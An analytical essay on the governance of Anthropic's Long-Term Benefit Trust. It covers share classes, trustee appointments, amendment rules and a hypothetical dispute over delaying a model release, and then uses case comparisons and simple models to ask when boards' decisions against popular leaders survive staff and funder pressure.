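Much of what outsiders know about the trust's internal rules comes from *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023). The three are a Yale law professor and two partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini. They helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, so they are a good source on the rules as they stood in 2023, but not a neutral one on whether the rules will work.

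The trust holds a single share of a special class, Class T, which earns no money and carries no vote on ordinary shareholder business. The share lets the trust elect the Class T directors and generally remove them. Anthropic phased in this right as time passed or the company raised more money, so the trust could elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. It reasoned that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that outsiders need more protection as its effects on them grow. The board now has seven seats, four of them for Class T directors.

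The trust has five seats. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search, and sitting trustees have since appointed new ones to one-year terms. The trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about each choice but do not need their agreement. When it announced a new trustee in 2026, Anthropic said that trustees own no equity, take no share of profits and are paid only for their time and service.

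Trustees can ask for any information or help they reasonably need for the trust's purpose. The company may refuse, for example, to protect customers' confidential information or when the burden of meeting a request would far outweigh its value. Anthropic must also warn the trust before it takes certain major steps. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) gives two examples from the charter as it stood before the share sale, neither of which covers an ordinary product launch: handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and a transfer of most of the company's shares.

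A right to notice is weaker than a veto. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. On loops's reading of the charter, however, the trustees could do this only through the directors they elect. The prospectus is consistent with that reading. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic states in the prospectus that the trustees have no authority to manage the company day to day or set its strategy.

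In 2023, Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the Long-Term Benefit Trust to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions. It wanted the trustees to think about extreme events and to make sure, for instance, that the company's leaders had reason to check future models for catastrophic risks before racing to bring them to market.

### Filling the seats

The trustees have been slow to use their one strong power. In early October 2026, by loops's count, the trust had directors in three of its four board seats: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The other directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, who probably held the seat that investors filled before the share sale.

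The trustees appointed Narasimhan in April 2026. In May Jay Kreps, another director they had appointed, stepped down after two years, presumably because of a conflict of interest. The trust's appointees had filled all four seats for only a few weeks, and more than four months after Kreps left, the trustees had not replaced him.

An empty seat matters more here than on most boards because six directors can split three to three. Under the charter in force in October, the chief executive then decides, if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the vote. The trustees have the right to elect a majority of the board, but the directors they elect will not be a majority until the trustees fill their fourth seat.

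The trust itself has also had empty seats. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, left within a year of Anthropic's announcement, and their seats stayed empty for months. The only one of the first five trustees who remains is the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. In October 2026 the other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who had just joined. One seat was vacant.

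All four have run large organisations or advised governments, but none has made a career in AI safety. Christiano, a former trustee, was such a specialist. He joined the board of the charity that controls OpenAI in September 2026, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The present trustees can ask the company for help in judging a model's risks, but they would then depend on the people whose judgement they were checking, much like the uninformed principal in Aghion and Tirole's model.

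Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of California's Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026. He left a vacancy on the trust in August, when he became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that the prospect of the job affected his work as a trustee. But a rule against owning shares does little to protect a trustee's independence if the company can hire him a few months later, and other trustees may now see such a job as a possibility.

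Trustees also advise the board and the company's leaders on decisions that involve serious risks. They may have influenced a release this way, since leaders who value their advice may act on it without a vote. But influence of this kind does not show what would happen if the chief executive rejected the trustees' advice.

### The founders' vote

Before the share sale Anthropic planned to create another special share, Class F, for a company owned by its seven co-founders. This share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Like the trust's share, it earns nothing. Most of the founders must agree on how to vote it; if they cannot, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the votes of the public's shares.

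The founders' ordinary shares would not give them such control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder owns about 240 million shares and that 846.8 million shares make up about 5 per cent of the company, so the seven together own roughly a tenth of it. Each has promised to give away 80 per cent of their stake, which would leave the seven with about 2 per cent of the shares and the same 50.1 per cent of the votes. Other buyers cannot outvote them, however many shares Anthropic sells. Amazon and Google mainly hold shares that carry no vote except where the law requires one.

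Employees other than the founders receive another class of stock, which lets them vote on only a few matters. Before the prospectus came out, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described this stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Nothing in that description would let staff overturn an appointment by the trustees.

Two small groups thus control the board. The trustees elect four directors and the founders elect three, and neither group can vote out the other's choices. Daniela Amodei chairs the board and sits on its committee for nominations and governance. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, Nasdaq's rules normally require independent directors on such a committee, but they exempt a company that one holder controls. Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect most of the board, so a power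 meant as a safeguard against management has helped an executive join the committee.

The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in their company for 90 days. The directors will then serve three-year terms in three groups, so about a third will face election each year. Staggered terms would make a hostile takeover harder. They could also slow down the trustees, since Delaware law usually requires shareholders to have cause to remove a director with a staggered term. Anthropic's charter can prevent this delay by keeping the trust's power to remove directors without cause.

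### Changing or ending the trust

Critics have worried about the amendment rules since Anthropic announced the trust. The rules involve both the company's charter, which creates the Class T share, and the trust agreement, which binds the trustees.

The charter looks fairly secure, as loops found no clause in the version from before the share sale that would let other shareholders override the trust. To turn the trust's share into an ordinary one, they would need the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of stock. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an earlier analysis of the charter, similarly concluded that the trust would be well protected from charter amendments once it elected three of five directors, but not necessarily from changes made through the trust agreement.

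Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make a change that materially alters the trust or its rights:

- The trustees and the stockholders can agree on it.
- The trustees and the company's directors could agree on it, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A large enough supermajority of stockholders can impose it without the trustees.

Unless Anthropic has changed these rules, the second route is no longer available. Closing it was sensible, because the trustees could otherwise have rewritten their own powers with the help of directors they had picked.

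The supermajority route is the contentious one. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that it might let stockholders overrule or abolish the trust. Fortune (2026) described a paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but singled out investors' power to terminate the trust by supermajority. Anthropic had already defended the rule. It called the trust an experiment and wrote that it is "rare to get something like this right on the first try", so it wanted a "failsafe" whose threshold would rise as the trust gained power.

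How much the failsafe threatens the trust depends on the threshold and on whether the founders' new share counts towards it. Neither Anthropic's 2023 account nor its lawyers' gives a percentage. If the threshold were 85 per cent and the share did count, the founders would start with 50.1 per cent of the vote and need another 34.9 points from the remaining 49.9, or about seven votes in every ten. Everyone else together would have less than half the vote, so impatient investors could not abolish the trust on their own, and the founders would be the one group whose support was essential. If the share did not count, investors might in principle abolish the trust against the wishes of both trustees and founders.

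If an ordinary majority of stockholders is enough for the first route, the trustees and the founders could rewrite the trust together. That would make it easy to fix flaws in the trust in good faith, but it would also let compliant trustees give away their successors' powers, and no public shareholder could outvote them.

### Who can hold the trustees to their purpose

Since a purpose trust has no beneficiaries, someone else has to be able to sue if the trustees break its rules. For a charitable trust, that is usually the state attorney general, as it was for Hershey's. Anthropic's trust is not set up as a charity, and its trust agreement gives the right to enforce it to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of the equity for long enough.

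This right to enforce the trust's rules probably doesn't let investors take over the trust, although some critics read it that way. Investors can use it to make trustees follow the rules, but not to write new ones. However, it leaves enforcement to investors, who have good reason to sue trustees who block a profitable product and little reason to sue trustees who never block anything. A member of the public who thought the trustees had ignored a dangerous model would have no obvious way to take them to court.

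Outsiders also had trouble checking any of this. The trust agreement was not public in early October 2026, and later that month the Wall Street Journal still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. A separate voting agreement, mentioned in the charter, was also unpublished, so outsiders could not tell whether it limited how the trustees may use their share. loops asked Anthropic to publish both documents and thought the share sale might lead to their release. The request was reasonable because any commercial reasons for keeping an investor contract private are weaker for rules that determine who can restrain a powerful AI developer on the public's behalf.

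Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, quoted by Stokel-Walker, put more weight on who the trustees were than on the trust's legal terms. He called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could either help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Since the trustees now choose new trustees themselves, those first choices could have lasting effects.

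### A hypothetical refusal

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a new model on 1 June. On 4 May the trustees read test results that alarm them. They want to delay the release for three more months of testing, but the managers think their safeguards are good enough. The board is the same as in early October 2026, with three of the trust's directors, three others and an empty seat, and the tie-break rule from that time still applies. The dates that follow are guesses, chosen to show which steps would take time.

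The trustees would first need to know of a reason to object. An ordinary launch may not trigger the duty to give notice, so they might have to learn of the results as advisers or by asking for them. They would also have to agree, and the four in office could split evenly. Suppose that three want the delay. Shah takes their case to Dario Amodei, who refuses on 8 May.

The trustees cannot order him to stop, so they turn to their three directors. They cannot give the directors orders either, and each director must decide independently how to balance profit against the company's mission. Stokel-Walker could not tell from the prospectus who makes the final decision on a risky release, and Frazier had seen no explicit rule that such a decision must go to the board. The board could still take up the decision. In 2023 Anthropic expected the board to make "the decisions of consequence", and gave deploying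 an AI system as an example of what directors might weigh.

The trustees lose the board vote on 11 May because they left a seat empty. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan vote for the delay, the other three vote against it, and Amodei breaks the tie in favour of the release.

The trustees could fill the seat quickly. A sole holder of a class of shares can normally elect a director in writing, without a meeting. If the trustees already have a candidate who knows the company, she could join on 13 May, study the evidence for a few days and provide the fourth vote on 18 May. The board would then order the delay two weeks after the trustees read the results. If the search takes as long as the last one, it will still be under way in September, and the model will have been on sale all summer.

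The trustees have a harder problem if one of the directors they elected agrees with management. They can remove him and elect somebody else, but a good candidate may hesitate to take a seat whose last holder was removed over a single vote. The new director would also need time to become informed, because a court would give little deference to someone who arrived with instructions and voted the same day. Even two or three weeks would be fast, and by then 1 June would have come. The board could still withdraw the model, because Anthropic runs its models on computers that it or its partners control, but customers would already depend on it.

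If Amodei ignored the board's order, four directors could dismiss him as chief executive, assuming the bylaws follow Delaware's usual rule. He would have an obvious conflict of interest in that vote, so he probably could not break a tie. But he would still be a director, and the trustees could not remove him because the founders' share elects his seat. His sister would still chair the board. OpenAI's directors removed Altman from their board in 2023, but Anthropic's would have to choose a successor and run the company with its former chief executive still on the board, unless they used a committee that excluded him for a time, as Market Basket's directors did with Demoulas's ally.

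The founders could not vote out the trust's directors, but they could resist in other ways. Anthropic or a group of large stockholders might sue the trustees for going beyond the trust's purpose. That claim looks weak, since delaying a model on safety grounds is close to what the trust exists for, but the suit might gain time. A suit over whether the new director held her seat lawfully could gain more time. Delaware's court spent seven months on the Market Basket case. Judges in such cases often tell both sides to preserve the status quo in the meantime, and the parties would then argue over whether releasing a model was ordinary business that could go ahead.

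The founders could also threaten to resign together but, unlike other employees, they could lose voting power by leaving. If founders who left Anthropic also had to leave the founders' company, the departure of five of the seven would end their 50.1 per cent vote after 90 days.

An attempt to amend the trust would probably come too late to save the June release, because gathering a supermajority of a listed company's shareholders takes time. Shareholders could still use an amendment to punish the trustees for the refusal. Trustees who voted for the delay could also lose their seats in the trust's own elections, because terms last one year and each of them would need colleagues' support to stay. The delay might therefore stand, but the power behind it might still fail the other two conditions for survival.

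Finding directors takes most of the time in this example, and the trustees could do this before any dispute begins. If all four directors understood the technical evidence and had already discussed with the trustees what would justify a delay, they could settle the matter at one meeting.

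## What separates decisions that held from decisions that were reversed

The best-known cases suggest that overseers usually lose the first time they defy a leader, but larger studies of dismissals suggest that they usually win. Nobody has directly measured how often a body's first decision against its leader's wishes survives.

### How often dismissals fail

The fullest public record of chief executive dismissals covers the S&P 1500, an index of about 1,500 listed American companies. *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018* (Gentry, Harrison and colleagues, 2021) uses news reports and company filings to classify 4,141 departures of chief executives. It counts 1,023 dismissals, 870 for job performance and 153 for personal conduct. The database covers 2,243 companies, so fewer than half of them dismissed a chief executive in those 19 years. For many of the boards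 that did, the dismissal was probably their first.

Boards push out more leaders than this, because many departures that look voluntary are not. *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) attributes close to half of departures to poor performance, whereas earlier studies classed 20 per cent as forced. Using its own measure and a broader index, the Russell 3000, the research firm exechange classed 39.8 per cent of departures in 2025 as forced (*CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025*).

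All these figures count only leaders who left, so they omit any dismissal the board reversed within days. Gentry and colleagues discarded 2,434 possible departures, some because the chief executive was still in office. But a reversal at a company of this size would be major business news. Even if 50 reversals had been forgotten, about 95 per cent of the dismissals would have held.

Studies of returning executives do not fill the gap. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Boomerang CEOs* compares 167 people who returned to lead S&P 1500 companies between 1992 and 2017 with more than 6,000 other chief executives, but it does not give the number who had been dismissed. Its first example, Steve Jobs, returned to Apple more than a decade after the board forced him out, so the board's decision counts as one that held. Founders made up 44 per cent of those who returned but only 4 per cent of all chief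 executives. A later count in Fortune's *Why boomerang CEOs aren't the worst option, according to new data* (2023) found only 13 returning leaders between 2018 and 2021.

*Exploring Involuntary Presidential Turnover in American Higher Education*, by Harris and Ellis, traced 1,029 presidencies at 256 institutions from 1988 to 2016. Of the 775 that had ended, 69 ended because the university dismissed the president or forced a resignation. In 14 of those cases, the main cause was a loss of the board's confidence. Harris and Ellis left out Teresa Sullivan of Virginia, whose removal was reversed, because she never left office. If hers was the only reversal, boards failed about once in 70 attempts, but Harris and Ellis were not looking for reversals, so there may have been more. There seem to be no such counts for hospital boards, trusts that overrule a company, or committees that block a product.

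### Votes of no confidence

University faculty can vote no confidence in a president, though the vote has no legal force. After 235 such votes between 1989 and 2022, 51 per cent of the leaders left within a year, according to press figures cited in *Votes of no confidence, failed or otherwise, damage both the faculty* (2025), a post on LetsGoDU, a blog about the University of Denver. Two former university presidents, Nietzel and Ambrose (2026), studied about 75 votes in *No-confidence votes in higher education are not just theatre* and also found that most of the leaders soon left.

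Community college presidents did slightly better. Research by William Austin, himself a college president, found that 51 per cent of those who faced a vote between 2008 and 2017 stayed in office, Higher Ed Dive reports. Only about 18 per cent of those who left were dismissed or did not have their contracts renewed, or roughly 9 per cent of all the presidents who faced a vote.

These figures don't show that the votes caused the departures. A president who provokes a vote is usually in trouble already, and Ambrose told Higher Ed Dive that earlier events make faculty more willing to act. Most of the votes also arise in the opposite situation from Virginia's, with the faculty wanting a president out and the board keeping him. If the board then dismisses him, it has the staff on its side, as WhidbeyHealth's board did when it dismissed Ron Telles in 2022.

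Faculty sometimes prefer the president to the board. In July 2026, Michigan State University faculty passed a motion of no confidence in the trustees but rejected one against the president by 740 votes to 522, Higher Ed Dive reported. The most helpful figure would show how boards fare when they dismiss a president whom the faculty support, but it is missing.

### Attempts that nobody hears about

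On 15 January 2026, the trustees of Skagit Valley College, a public college in Washington State, met in closed session for 75 minutes and then voted unanimously to end the contract of their president, Dr. Villa, with immediate effect (*Special Meeting Minutes*, 2026). A week later, the commissioners of WhidbeyHealth, a nearby hospital, dismissed Nathan Staggs and reinstated him at the same meeting. Anyone collecting examples of boards that lost control will find the hospital and probably miss the college, so famous reversals make failure look more common than it is.

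Some failures also stay hidden, because a director may sound out two colleagues, find no majority and drop the idea. Ilya Sutskever considered removing Sam Altman as OpenAI's CEO for at least a year before he thought he had the votes, and outsiders would not have known if he had given up.

Overseers who expect to lose may never act, like the court in Mailath and colleagues' model, which withholds orders that people would ignore. Suppose 100 boards want to dismiss their leader. Sixty are confident of winning and act, and 57 of them succeed. The other 40 don't try, and would have failed if they had. An observer sees a success rate of 95 per cent, although only 57 of the 100 boards could have removed their leader. A high success rate among ordinary companies is therefore poor evidence about an untested body whose leader is unusually popular.

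### Eleven decisions compared

The table compares eleven contested decisions. "Held" means only that the decision stood, not that the overseers kept their seats or powers. The table leaves out the two delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested, because its chair said nobody resisted them.

| Decision | Result | Successor ready | Reasons given | Senior managers' side | Staff able to leave | Funder's side | Outside enforcer |
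|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hershey sale, 2002 | Reversed in eight weeks | Not applicable | Yes | Chief executive against trustees | Unclear | The trust was the controlling owner | Attorney general and court, against trustees |
| University of Virginia, 2012 | Reversed in 18 days | No | Vague at first | Provost and deans turned to president | Few | Donors divided | Governor set a deadline |
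| Market Basket, 2014 | Reversed by a sale after two months | Yes | Yes; how publicly is unclear | Many with leader | Unclear; they could stop work | Majority owners with board, customers with leader | None |
| Tulare medical staff, 2016 | Reversed after 29 months | Yes, a new body | Unclear | Unclear | Probably, but most stayed | Unclear | Court first refused to intervene |
| Huntsman institute, 2017 | Reversed in eight days | Yes | None in public | Divided | Unclear | With leader | None acted |
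| Martha's Vineyard, 2017 | Held | Yes, a former chief executive | Almost none | Unclear | Unclear | Owner with trustees | None |
| WhidbeyHealth, 2022 | Held | Within about a week | Unclear | Unclear; doctors against leader | Probably | Unclear | None known |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Reversed in five days | Yes, but she changed sides | One vague sentence | Mostly with leader | Yes, as a group | With leader | None acted |
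| Market Basket, 2025 | Held | No single person at first | Yes | Divided; leader's allies suspended | Unclear; they could stop work | Majority owners with board | Court upheld it later |
| Novo Nordisk, 2025 | Held | Yes | Yes | Chief executive with foundation | Unclear; little reason to | The foundation was the controlling owner | None |
| WhidbeyHealth, 2026 | Reversed at the same meeting | Yes, a stranger | None | Executives unclear; doctors with leader | Threatened to | Unclear | None acted |

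In all seven reversals, someone the organisation needed, or who had legal authority over it, opposed the decision. That is almost true by definition, since overseers seldom back down unless someone can impose consequences for refusing. The opponents included AI researchers, lorry drivers, a billionaire donor and an attorney general, and no single kind appears in every reversal. People of some standing inside the organisation also objected openly each time, but they did so at Market Basket in 2025 too, and that decision held.

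Having a successor ready did not keep a dismissal from failing. Four of the five dismissals that failed had a named replacement from the start or almost at once. Market Basket's directors suspended Demoulas in 2025 without naming a replacement. The board still had not named a permanent chief executive when it chose a new president the following April, according to Concord Monitor's *Operations director will take over as Market Basket president* (2026). This is not very unusual, since companies name a permanent successor at once in only 67 per cent of successions, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Does CEO Turnover Data Tell Us About Succession Planning?* (2022).

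Whether a body gave reasons did not determine whether its decision held, either. OpenAI, the University of Utah and WhidbeyHealth's commissioners in 2026 explained little or nothing, and their decisions were reversed. Martha's Vineyard's trustees explained just as little, but their decision held. Hershey's trustees gave a clear reason and were reversed anyway.

The owner's support looks like a better explanation. Owners supported three of the four decisions that held, and in the fourth, at WhidbeyHealth in 2022, the funders' position is unclear. But Market Basket's majority owners also backed the 2014 dismissal, then sold their shares under pressure. Hershey's trustees held the controlling vote themselves, and a court stopped them. An owner's support seems to help most when the owner will not sell and no official can intervene.

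Market Basket's two removals allow a closer comparison because they involved the same leader and the same complaint, yet one was reversed and the other held. But the owners' willingness to sell, the board's preparation and the appeal of the leader's cause had all changed by 2025, so the two cases cannot show how much each change contributed.

WhidbeyHealth provides a less closely matched pair of decisions. The doctors got their way both times, but the executives and commissioners had changed. *Medical staff confident in CEO, not so much HealthTech* (South Whidbey Record, 2026) reports that in 2026, three of the five commissioners had won election only two months earlier, and two were at their first meeting. Their inexperience might explain part of the doctors' apparent influence.

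Eleven cases are too few to rank the causes. Six conditions, each present or absent, make 64 possible combinations, and eleven cases can cover at most eleven of them. Counting cases also can't separate causes that nearly always occur together, and these conditions affect one another. For example, a board that explains nothing may lose its managers, and funders may then follow the managers.

The entries also depend on the judgement of people who know how each case ended. If OpenAI's staff had accepted Mira Murati as interim chief executive, the board's choice of her would now look like good preparation. Gentry and colleagues compared their classification with three earlier ones and found disagreement in 10 to 25 per cent of cases, even on the simpler question of what counted as a dismissal. One earlier dataset listed the head of the telecoms company Avaya as leaving voluntarily in 2006 because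 he stayed on as chairman for two months, though his departure followed a steep fall in profit. An error rate of 10 to 25 per cent would change between one and three rows of the table.

### Whether the reversed decisions were simply worse

A different explanation is that the overseers who lost had made worse decisions and that staff and funders could tell. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. OpenAI's directors barely checked their evidence, and Virginia's rector skipped the board's own evaluation procedure. Utah's administrators broke an agreement to consult the donor's foundation. The hospital at Tulare later admitted that its board had violated the doctors' rights.

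Most of these faults are procedural, though, and a board can follow a bad procedure and still reach the right conclusion. The decisions that held had faults too. Joseph Woodin said the Martha's Vineyard trustees had never given him a review or a warning, and Market Basket's directors acted partly on unchecked rumours.

Market Basket is the hardest case for this explanation because the complaint was well founded both times. According to the chair's account in Laster's ruling, Demoulas agreed on the day of his suspension in 2025 that he had complied with none of the board's five requests. The 2025 board arguably made a better decision, because it put its requests in writing and waited nine months. But careful preparation also makes a decision harder to resist, so if it counts as part of a good decision, both explanations predict the same result.

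How a leader fares after reinstatement is often a poor test of who was right. MIT Sloan Management Review found that companies under returning chief executives had annual stock performance 10.1 per cent lower than companies under first-time ones. Fortune reports the data firm Insightia's explanation that returning leaders inherit companies already in trouble, but the gap in the first study remained when returning leaders were compared with others hired in a crisis. Neither finding is much help in judging someone who comes back after five days. Good results also don't show whether a leader kept the board informed, which Demoulas was accused of failing to do. Laster's finding that the board has had timely information since his dismissal is more relevant to that charge.

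Outcomes appear to depend on more than the merits. *Voting 'No Confidence' in the University President* (Banner, 2025) found that female presidents of American public universities were significantly more likely than male presidents to leave office after a no-confidence vote. The complaints against the women may have been more serious, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

People's reasons for changing sides would be better evidence. If they learned that the accusations were false, the decision was probably bad. If they learned only what would happen if they persisted, pressure is the better explanation. At OpenAI, Helen Toner and Sutskever both explained their change of course by the consequences of persisting. Virginia's trustees had already heard Sullivan's defence and reconsidered only after further protest. The WhidbeyHealth case is more mixed. Mark Borden told the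 South Whidbey Record that he had been "hoodwinked" into his vote, so he may have changed his mind because he had learned something new.

A larger study could ask experienced directors to judge a few hundred dismissals from the papers each board had when it decided, with names and outcomes removed. If dismissals hold because they are justified, those the directors rate as sound should survive even when staff and funders object. If the outcome depends on pressure, weak dismissals should survive under a firm owner, and sound ones should fail when the organisation cannot replace the people who object. Few boards would hand over such papers, and existing studies cannot make this comparison. Harris and Ellis could not judge whether a removal was justified. Nietzel and Ambrose consider some no-confidence votes justified and others impulsive, but they already knew how the disputes had ended when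 they judged them.

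## How staff and funders can overturn a lawful decision

If a board dismisses an organisation's leader, the staff can leave too. The board may therefore control everything the organisation owns but little of what makes it valuable.

### Power over assets and power over people

Economists long explained power inside a firm mainly by ownership. No contract covers every event, so people bargain over what it leaves out, and whoever owns the equipment can stop the others from using it. If a baker and the bakery's owner can't agree, the owner keeps the oven. In *Power in a Theory of the Firm*, Rajan and Zingales (1998) argue that access to a critical resource, such as a machine, an idea or a talented person, is another source of power. People who get access can specialise in working with the resource and become hard to replace. Rajan and Zingales argue that access can motivate people better than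 ownership, partly because people with access gain power only if they put in the right effort.

Their later article, *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, uses the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi as an example. Institutional investors who disliked the agency's direction tried to cut the pay of its chairman, Maurice Saatchi. He left, and many key executives and some important clients went with him. The investors still had all their legal rights, but his colleagues and clients were used to working with him and would have been much less productive without him. Rajan and Zingales think the directors should have started building their own power much earlier, for example by deciding who reported to whom and who saw which clients.

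Easier finance has weakened owners further. Managers who wanted to start a rival business once needed their employer's money for equipment, but now they can often raise it from outside investors. One remedy Rajan and Zingales discuss is delayed vesting, which gives employees shares they keep only if they stay. But if staff think a board's decision will make those shares worthless, delayed vesting gives them a financial reason to fight it.

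The ownership theory also fits large organisations poorly. Hart and Holmstrom (2002) observe in *Theory of firm scope* that it seems to describe owner-run firms better than large companies, whose chief executives often own only a small share.

The power a board gets from ownership depends on the business. If Novo Nordisk's scientists all resigned, the company would still have its patents and factories. An AI company is somewhere between a drug company and an advertising agency, because it owns its trained models, but much of the knowledge of how to build the next one is in its employees' heads.

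In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people in an organisation that is going wrong can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them slower to leave. Easy exit can weaken voice, because the most capable critics may go first. But complaints also get their force from the possibility of exit, since leaders will concede something to people whose departure would do more harm than the concession. The University of Virginia's professors had to rely almost entirely on voice in 2012, whereas OpenAI's staff could back theirs with a threat to leave for Microsoft.

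### When a board should hold out

Suppose a board has dismissed its chief executive and the staff threaten to leave unless he returns. Suppose also that the board rates how well the organisation would serve its purpose at 100 if the staff stay under a new leader, 60 if the old leader returns, and 10 if the staff leave.

Let *p* be the chance of a mass departure if the board refuses. Holding out is then worth, on average,

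*100(1 − p) + 10p = 100 − 90p*.

Taking the old leader back is worth 60 for certain. The board should hold out only if *100 − 90p* exceeds 60, where *p* is the probability that the staff leave. That requires *p* to be below 40/90, or about 0.44. If *p* were 0.48, the board would think the staff more likely to stay than to leave, but it should still give way because it would lose so much if they left.

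A funder can raise *p* by offering to hire the staff at their present pay, because they can then resign without going months without wages. If the offer raises *p* from 0.3 to 0.6, the value of holding out falls from 73 to 46, and the board should now give way, even if nobody thinks any better of the old leader.

The board can also prepare for a walkout. If a plan raises the organisation's value after a mass departure from 10 to 40, holding out is worth *100 − 60p*. The limit on *p* then rises to about 0.67. Even with *p* at 0.6 after the funder's offer, holding out would be worth 64, and the board could refuse.

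In general, if the organisation is worth *N* under the new leader, *R* with the old leader restored and *C* after a collapse, the limit is *(N − R)/(N − C)*. The table shows how the limit changes.

| Situation | New leader, staff stay (*N*) | Old leader returns (*R*) | Staff leave (*C*) | Board should hold out if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 60 | 10 | 0.44 |
| Board has a plan for a walkout | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.67 |
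| Successor is weaker | 75 | 60 | 10 | 0.23 |
| Old leader accepts limits on his power | 100 | 75 | 10 | 0.28 |

A weak successor cuts the limit roughly in half. The last row shows why a dismissed leader may offer concessions even when he is winning. If he accepts an investigation or gives up his board seat, as Altman did, the directors have less reason to keep fighting.

In this example, directors who think a collapse would be no worse than the old leader's return would value a collapse at 60 or more, so they could gain but not lose by holding out. At OpenAI, Microsoft's offer to hire the staff weakened the case for holding out, because a walkout would no longer have stopped the work.

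All three values are the board's own opinions. If the directors have misjudged the old leader and his return is really worth 95, the formula won't show the mistake, and they may hold out when they should give way.

### How a letter gathers signatures

Boards have to estimate *p* from what they can see, which is often a letter with a count of signatures. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) studies decisions that people make partly by watching others, such as whether to join a riot or a strike. Each person has a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks.

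In a hypothetical organisation with 100 employees, twelve are devoted to the dismissed leader and will sign a letter at once. Most of the others will sign only after enough colleagues have.

| Employees | Signatures they wait for | Total once they have signed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 18 | 10 | 30 |
| 25 | 30 | 55 |
| 25 | 50 | 80 |
| 15 | 75 | 95 |
| 5 | Never sign | 95 |

Newspapers would report that 95 per cent of the staff support the leader, although only 12 per cent would have signed alone. Now suppose that three of those twelve people are more cautious and wait for ten signatures. Nine people sign, and nobody else is willing to be the tenth. This small difference in caution reduces the total from 95 signatures to nine, even though the staff's opinions are almost the same.

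A hiring offer makes signing less risky for employees, so it lowers their thresholds for doing so. If it lowers every threshold above zero by one, the stalled letter starts gaining signatures again and reaches 95.

Signing is also easier than resigning. Suppose that, apart from the devoted twelve, each employee who signed would need to see five more colleagues resign than he needed to see sign. The twelve would leave, and nobody would follow, because the next group would need to see 15 resignations first. A letter with 95 signatures could therefore be followed by only 12 resignations, unless it persuaded the rest that everyone was about to leave.

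Granovetter's own example is even more finely balanced. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, everyone ends up rioting. If the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, only one person riots. Granovetter concludes that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". The error can go either way, since a letter that gets nowhere may still have had widespread support. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes a group in which everyone wants to act but nobody starts, because each member is waiting for one other person to act first.

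Macy and Evtushenko also found that such groups become much more predictable if people sometimes act against their thresholds, as real people surely do. So one cautious employee is unlikely to determine whether a real letter succeeds. But the number of signatures would still be a poor measure of how the average employee feels.

### Four reasons to sign

Thresholds don't reveal motives either. An employee who adores the leader may sign late because her visa depends on her job, while a colleague who dislikes the leader may sign early to protect his own shares. The main motives in these disputes are affection for the leader, money at risk, fear that the organisation will collapse, and pressure from colleagues. The board needs to know which are common, because a guarantee for employees' shares won't win over the leader's admirers, and a better successor won't help someone who is afraid of annoying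 a manager.

If staff support a leader out of affection, they should show it before anyone has offered them jobs or put a share sale in doubt, and they should keep supporting him when it costs them money. If they follow him to a new venture for lower pay, they probably believe in him.

A researcher could test whether money motivated employees to sign by comparing those of similar rank and length of service who hold very different amounts of unsold shares. If those with the most shares signed much sooner, money probably mattered. The company could test this more directly by guaranteeing the share sale regardless of who was in charge. People who had signed only to save the sale should then lose interest in the leader.

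Employees who fear a collapse would probably accept any capable leader who could prevent one. Their support for the old leader would probably weaken if the main funder and the senior managers promised to stay under the new one.

Few people will admit to signing an open letter under pressure, so a secret ballot would help show whether they did. If 95 per cent sign a letter supporting the leader but only 60 per cent back the leader in the ballot, pressure probably explains much of the difference. Without a ballot, a board could check whether signatures came in team by team, soon after each manager signed. That pattern would suggest pressure, though a team may simply agree with its manager.

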